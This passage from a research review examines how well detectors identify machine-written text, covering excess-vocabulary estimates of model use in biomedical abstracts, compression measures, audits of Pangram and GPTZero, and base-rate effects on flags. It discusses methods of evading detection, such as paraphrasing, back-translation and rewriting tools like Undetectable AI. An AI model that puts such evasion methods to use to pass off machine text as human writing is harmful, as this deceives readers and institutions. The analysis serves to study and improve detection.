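DIPPER partly replaced the trace that Binoculars measures. Binoculars separated paraphrased machine texts from untouched human texts with an AUROC of 0.935, but it still reached 0.81 when both kinds were paraphrased, so much of the original difference survived. Back-translation almost fully replaced the trace that RADAR measures, with corresponding AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.554. Mean log-likelihood gave a very different result on the same back-translated texts. Its AUROC was 0.25 against untouched human texts, which looks like successful evasion, but 0.85 when both kinds were back-translated,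 compared with 0.91 for the originals. Back-translation had shifted the trace without removing it, and RADAR did not detect what remained.

The style-imitating paraphraser is best described as diluting the traces, since averaging over many texts made its output detectable again. However, Rivera Soto and colleagues compared its output only with human texts that had not been paraphrased, so the signal that builds up over many texts could come from the paraphraser itself. Traces can also be diluted within one text. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) prove that if a share α of a machine text's sentences is indistinguishable from human writing, the number of independent sentences a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α)². The detector needs four times as many sentences if half of them are human-like, and 100 times as many if 90%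 are.

Erasure is the hardest of these to establish. An AUROC of 0.5 shows only that one detector can't use any traces that remain, and RADAR's failure on back-translated text shows how misleading such a score can be. Proving erasure would require the best possible detector, or at least a wide range of detectors and many texts. The texts would also have to be compared with human writing that had been rewritten in the same way. Researchers can set up that comparison in an experiment, but someone who receives a finished text usually doesn't know whether anyone rewrote it or what they used.

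## Observations of published text and of detectors in use

Published text rarely comes with a record of how it was produced, so researchers usually can't check a detector's result on it directly. Instead, they compare large collections of text, such as articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or a website written by people and one written by models.

### How well text compresses

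One such comparison uses the compression program gzip and needs no language model. Gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and by giving common symbols shorter codes. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) measured texts by their compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size. A 3,000-byte text that shrinks to 1,350 bytes has a ratio of 0.45, and a more repetitive text has a lower ratio.

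The first comparison used a public collection in which people and six models had continued the same passages. Because the compression ratio depends on length, it covered only texts of 466 to 489 words. On average, the models' texts compressed further than the human ones, although their word entropy was similar, so the extra regularity must come from how the models arrange their words rather than from a smaller vocabulary. After about 20 sentences, the models' texts kept getting more compressible, while the ratio for human texts levelled off.

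A classifier that combined the ratio with measures of vocabulary and repetition was right 93% of the time. However, if the seven sources contributed equally, always answering "machine" would be right 86% of the time. The instruction-tuned Llama models were closer to human text than their base versions, whereas Pangram and GPTZero show the reverse. Base models tend to repeat themselves, which gzip detects and those detectors may not.

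The separation was less stable outside this controlled setting. Hadad and colleagues compared 9,279 Wikipedia pages with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which the model Grok rewrites and expands Wikipedia's content. The Grokipedia pages compressed further. The difference was clear within about 50 sentences but smaller at 500, partly because Grok mostly rewrites the beginning of a page. Posts on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts, compressed slightly less well than Reddit posts from before 2018. The Moltbook posts are short, and prompts for casual conversation may have made them less regular. A low compression ratio is therefore not a dependable sign of machine text. Random strings of words had the highest ratios of all, so a high ratio isn't a sign of human text either.

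### Words that became too common

Word counts have produced stronger evidence, at least for scientific writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. To estimate the share of abstracts expected to contain each word in 2024, they extended a straight line through its shares in 2021 and 2022. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. A word found in 10.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 10.2% in 2022 would have an expected share of 10.6% in 2024.

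They then compared the observed share with the expected one, as a difference and as a ratio. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The COVID pandemic had also produced excess words, up to 190 a year, but almost all of them were related to the pandemic itself. In 2024 there were 454 excess words, of which 379 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

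If language models account for the excess, they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts, and combining words raises this minimum. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", the excess was 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. The researchers caution that native English speakers may use models just as often but be better at removing the unnatural words.

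The true share can be much higher than the excess. Let o be the observed share of texts with a marker word, h the share expected if people had written everything unaided, m the share among texts that a model processed, and β the proportion of such texts. Then

o = (1 − β) × h + β × m, so β = (o − h) / (m − h).

Let β be the share of abstracts written or edited with AI, m the share of those that contain a given word, h the share of abstracts expected to contain it without AI, and o the share observed to contain it. The value of m is unknown but can't exceed 1, so β is at least (o − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in one collection, against an expected 33%. The excess is 17 percentage points, but the minimum for β is higher, at 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

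Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak turned this minimum into an estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). They chose sets of marker words large enough that nearly every processed text should contain at least one, which brings m close to 1. From about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, they estimated that models had helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 53% in 2025. For full papers, the estimate reached 89% in December 2025, which includes papers where a model edited only part of the text.

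These estimates depend on h, a forecast of how people would have written without models. Suppose o is 0.98 and h is 0.90, which gives a β of 80%. If people have picked up enough of the vocabulary to raise h to 0.94, β is only 67%. People have adopted some of it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly in unscripted podcast conversations after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a chatbot's words after a short exchange with it. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is smaller and slower than that of direct editing, and note that over 70% of researchers in a mid-2025 survey said they used models for help with writing.

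The choice of estimator matters at least as much. For Korean abstracts from 2026, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports 16.1% using a strict lower bound and 72.1% using a version of Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator.

### What happened once the words were known

Marker words become less useful for detection when people learn about them. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and several similar words became much rarer in abstracts soon after researchers pointed them out in early 2024. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which attracts less notice, kept rising. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) studied 1.8 million articles and found that marker words were 81.8% more frequent from March 2023 to December 2025 than their earlier trend predicted, although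 their frequency declined during 2025.

Writers may be deleting these words, or newer models may be using them less, and word counts alone can't show which is happening. Models have changed, though. InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026) reports a comparison by the company Graphite, which had models summarize and rewrite 10,000 texts from before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using the long dash, a well-known sign of machine text, but used "this matters" 116 times as often as people did.

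Investigators can derive a new word list from current text. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used Kobak and colleagues' method, choosing separate words for each year, and estimated that models had influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. With a fixed list, a change in the models' vocabulary would have looked like a change in how much they were used.

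In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* described a study of 18,989 abstracts. The share containing "delve" fell from 2.75% in 2024 to 0.12% in an incomplete sample for 2026. AI-associated words had risen about sevenfold in computational linguistics and fivefold in neuroscience since late 2022, with little change in mathematics. The article attributes the figures to an "open study" by Fırat Mıhcı but names no paper, and none appears to have been published. Mıhcı founded HumanizeMy.ai, which offers to make machine text sound human, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that word-based detection is failing. The fall in "delve" agrees with Geng and Trotta's finding. Word counts don't establish the article's larger claim, that rewritten machine text is entering the scientific record as human writing, because they don't show how authors produced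 the abstracts.

### Why a collection shows what one document doesn't

In the engineering study, the share of abstracts with at least one marker word rose from 33.0% before ChatGPT to 54.4% afterwards. The presence of a marker word therefore multiplies the odds that an abstract dates from the later period by only 1.65. Classifying abstracts solely by whether they contain a marker word gives an AUROC of 0.61.

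In a sample of 100 independent abstracts, about 33 should contain a marker word if they come from the earlier period, and about 54 if they come from the later one. Assigning samples with 45 or more such abstracts to the later period would correctly classify about 98% of later samples and misclassify fewer than 1% of earlier ones. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that repeated samples improve detection in this way. With hundreds of thousands of abstracts, even a shift of one percentage point is easy to detect. But this method detects a change in the collection without showing which abstracts caused it.

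The change may also have other causes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, points out that a shift in vocabulary combines changes in how people write with changes in who is writing. If more authors from one country start to publish, average word use can change even if no author's style does.

A single document can provide stronger evidence if it contains several marker words. *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025) found that such words increasingly occur in the same papers, with the association between "underscore" and "pivotal" rising from 0.032 in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024. An abstract that contains "delve", "intricate", "interplay" and "pivotal" is more suspicious than one that contains only "crucial". Most documents don't contain so many marker words, so institutions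 that have to judge documents individually use trained detectors.

### Two audits that seem to disagree

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching texts by four models. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and its AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every model and genre. GPTZero's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives below 0.5% without missing many more machine texts, and it still caught most texts altered by StealthGPT, a tool for making machine text pass as human.

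*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, August 2026) bases the claim in its title on tests of Pangram and GPTZero with academic abstracts.

| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts | News, blogs, novels, résumés, product and restaurant reviews | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25 |
| Threshold | Best value for each detector on the test texts, as well as several others | 0.50 for both detectors |
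| False positives on text from before ChatGPT | Near zero for Pangram | None for either detector |
| Human writing edited by a model | No test | Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones; GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% |
| Machine text after a rewriting tool | Pangram's miss rate stayed low (StealthGPT) | Both detectors missed over 96% (Undetectable AI) |

The audits' results agree for unaltered human text from before ChatGPT, but neither audit can establish a very low error rate for a particular kind of writing. Even if a detector made no errors on the 300 news articles or the 100 restaurant reviews, its true error rate could still be about 1% for news articles and 3% for restaurant reviews. The error rates at Jabarian and Imas's best thresholds are also somewhat too low, because they chose the thresholds on the same texts they used to measure the errors.

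Much of the apparent conflict is over what should count as an error. Karr and colleagues call their edits light, but they asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. The model could choose much of the final wording, so a flag may be correct about the wording, as with the polished human texts in Shill and Nandi's test. Jabarian and Imas raise the problem of edited writing but tested no edited texts. They suggest that a school that permits editing should set a strict limit on false positives, so that edited work is less likely to be flagged. Karr and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, since raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of edited recent abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%.

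Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023–25. The rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues don't count these as false positives, because nobody knows how the abstracts were written. Many of the flags are probably correct, because Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts and researchers were using models to help write about half of biomedical abstracts by 2025.

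The two tests of rewriting tools gave conflicting results, but they involved different products, settings and dates. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether Undetectable AI preserved the meaning of the abstracts, which grew from 180 to 229 words on average. Together, the tests show that a detector that resists one rewriting tool doesn't necessarily resist another.

### Errors that depend on the model version

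A larger test found that a detector's miss rate varied widely with the model that wrote the text, which can help explain why a detector does almost perfectly in one audit and poorly in another. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions reduce abstracts from 2009–2018 to their key points and then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from 2026. Newer models were not consistently harder to detect.

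Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught most of the next model's rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The word frequencies of these two models differed most from their predecessors'. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models also missed nearly all of GPT-4's rewrites. The changes in vocabulary that make marker words go out of date seem to affect trained detectors as well.

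Nakajima and Mizuno tested two ways to cover all 23 versions at once. Running 23 specialized detectors and flagging an abstract if any of them did caught almost all rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The false positive rate also depends on which labels an institution acts on. GPTZero labels a text "AI", "mixed" or "human", with low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives for the "AI" label, but about ten times as many when "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results were also counted.

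### How often a flag is right

How far to trust a flag also depends on how common machine-written text is, as in Schnell's example of a class of essays. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars detected 74% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, if 5% of 100,000 texts are machine-written, Binoculars correctly flags 3,700 and wrongly flags 950, so about 80% of its flags are right. If only 0.1% are machine-written, it correctly flags 74 and wrongly flags 999, so about 7% are right.

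A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 74 here. A detector with a lower false positive rate can therefore give more trustworthy flags, even if it misses most machine texts. The table applies Pangram's results on abstracts, including one false positive in 5,000, to three levels of prevalence.

| Share of texts that are machine-written | Binoculars | Pangram, GPT-5 rewrites | Pangram, Muse-Glimmer rewrites |
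|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 1% | 43% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 82% | 50% |

The bottom row is uncertain because its rate is estimated from a single error. The 95% confidence interval extends to 0.11%, and at that rate the last two figures in the row would be 46% and 16%.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had Pangram analyse every submission to its position paper track in 2026 and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. At a false positive rate of 0.11%, Pangram would wrongly flag only about one paper if all of the roughly 970 submissions were human-written. This assumes that the rate is the same for position papers as for the abstracts in the test, which nobody has shown. Where model use is this common, the harder question is usually whether the author used the model in a way the rules allow, and a more accurate detector wouldn't resolve it.

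### People who write to rules

Human writers are under optimization pressure too. An author who has to follow a template, a length limit or a house style has fewer acceptable wordings to choose from, and could therefore favor standard phrases, much as a model does. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* tests this idea on 1,882 Russian texts, 803 of them written by people and published before 2022. Its results only partly support the idea.

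In the controlled part of the experiment, four models wrote on 45 tasks, once with a neutral brief and once with strict editorial rules. The texts written under strict rules scored as more machine-like on a trained classifier and on an index of style features, although the index rose only because of formatting. Two other measures, average surprise and a judging model's verdict, did not change significantly. When instead instructed to avoid typical machine features, the models produced texts that scored as more human on three measures but more machine-like on the judging model's verdict.

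The classifier's median false positive rate on human texts was 3.8% overall and 6.6% for academic prose, which follows the strictest conventions. All the academic texts were scientific, however, so subject and genre could explain the difference as well as the conventions could. Texts written to templates for search engines had a median rate of only 2.6%, but this rose to 37.7% when the classifier was trained without any texts from that genre. For these texts, false positives seem to depend less on the template than on whether the training data included the genre.

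Professional editing allows a cleaner comparison because the author and content stay the same. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, before and after human editors revised them under 25 pages of guidelines. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered the rate for MAGE, a trained detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Binoculars flagged almost nothing before or after editing, while four simple measures of predictability flagged nearly everything at their default thresholds. Human writing under constraint can therefore carry a trace like a model's, but whether it looks more or less machine-made depends on the detector.

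Formatting alone can change a classifier's verdict. Removing the bold markers from one machine-written Russian document left the words unchanged but caused the software to count some headings as prose. The classifier's probability that a machine had written the document fell from at least 97% to at most 23%.
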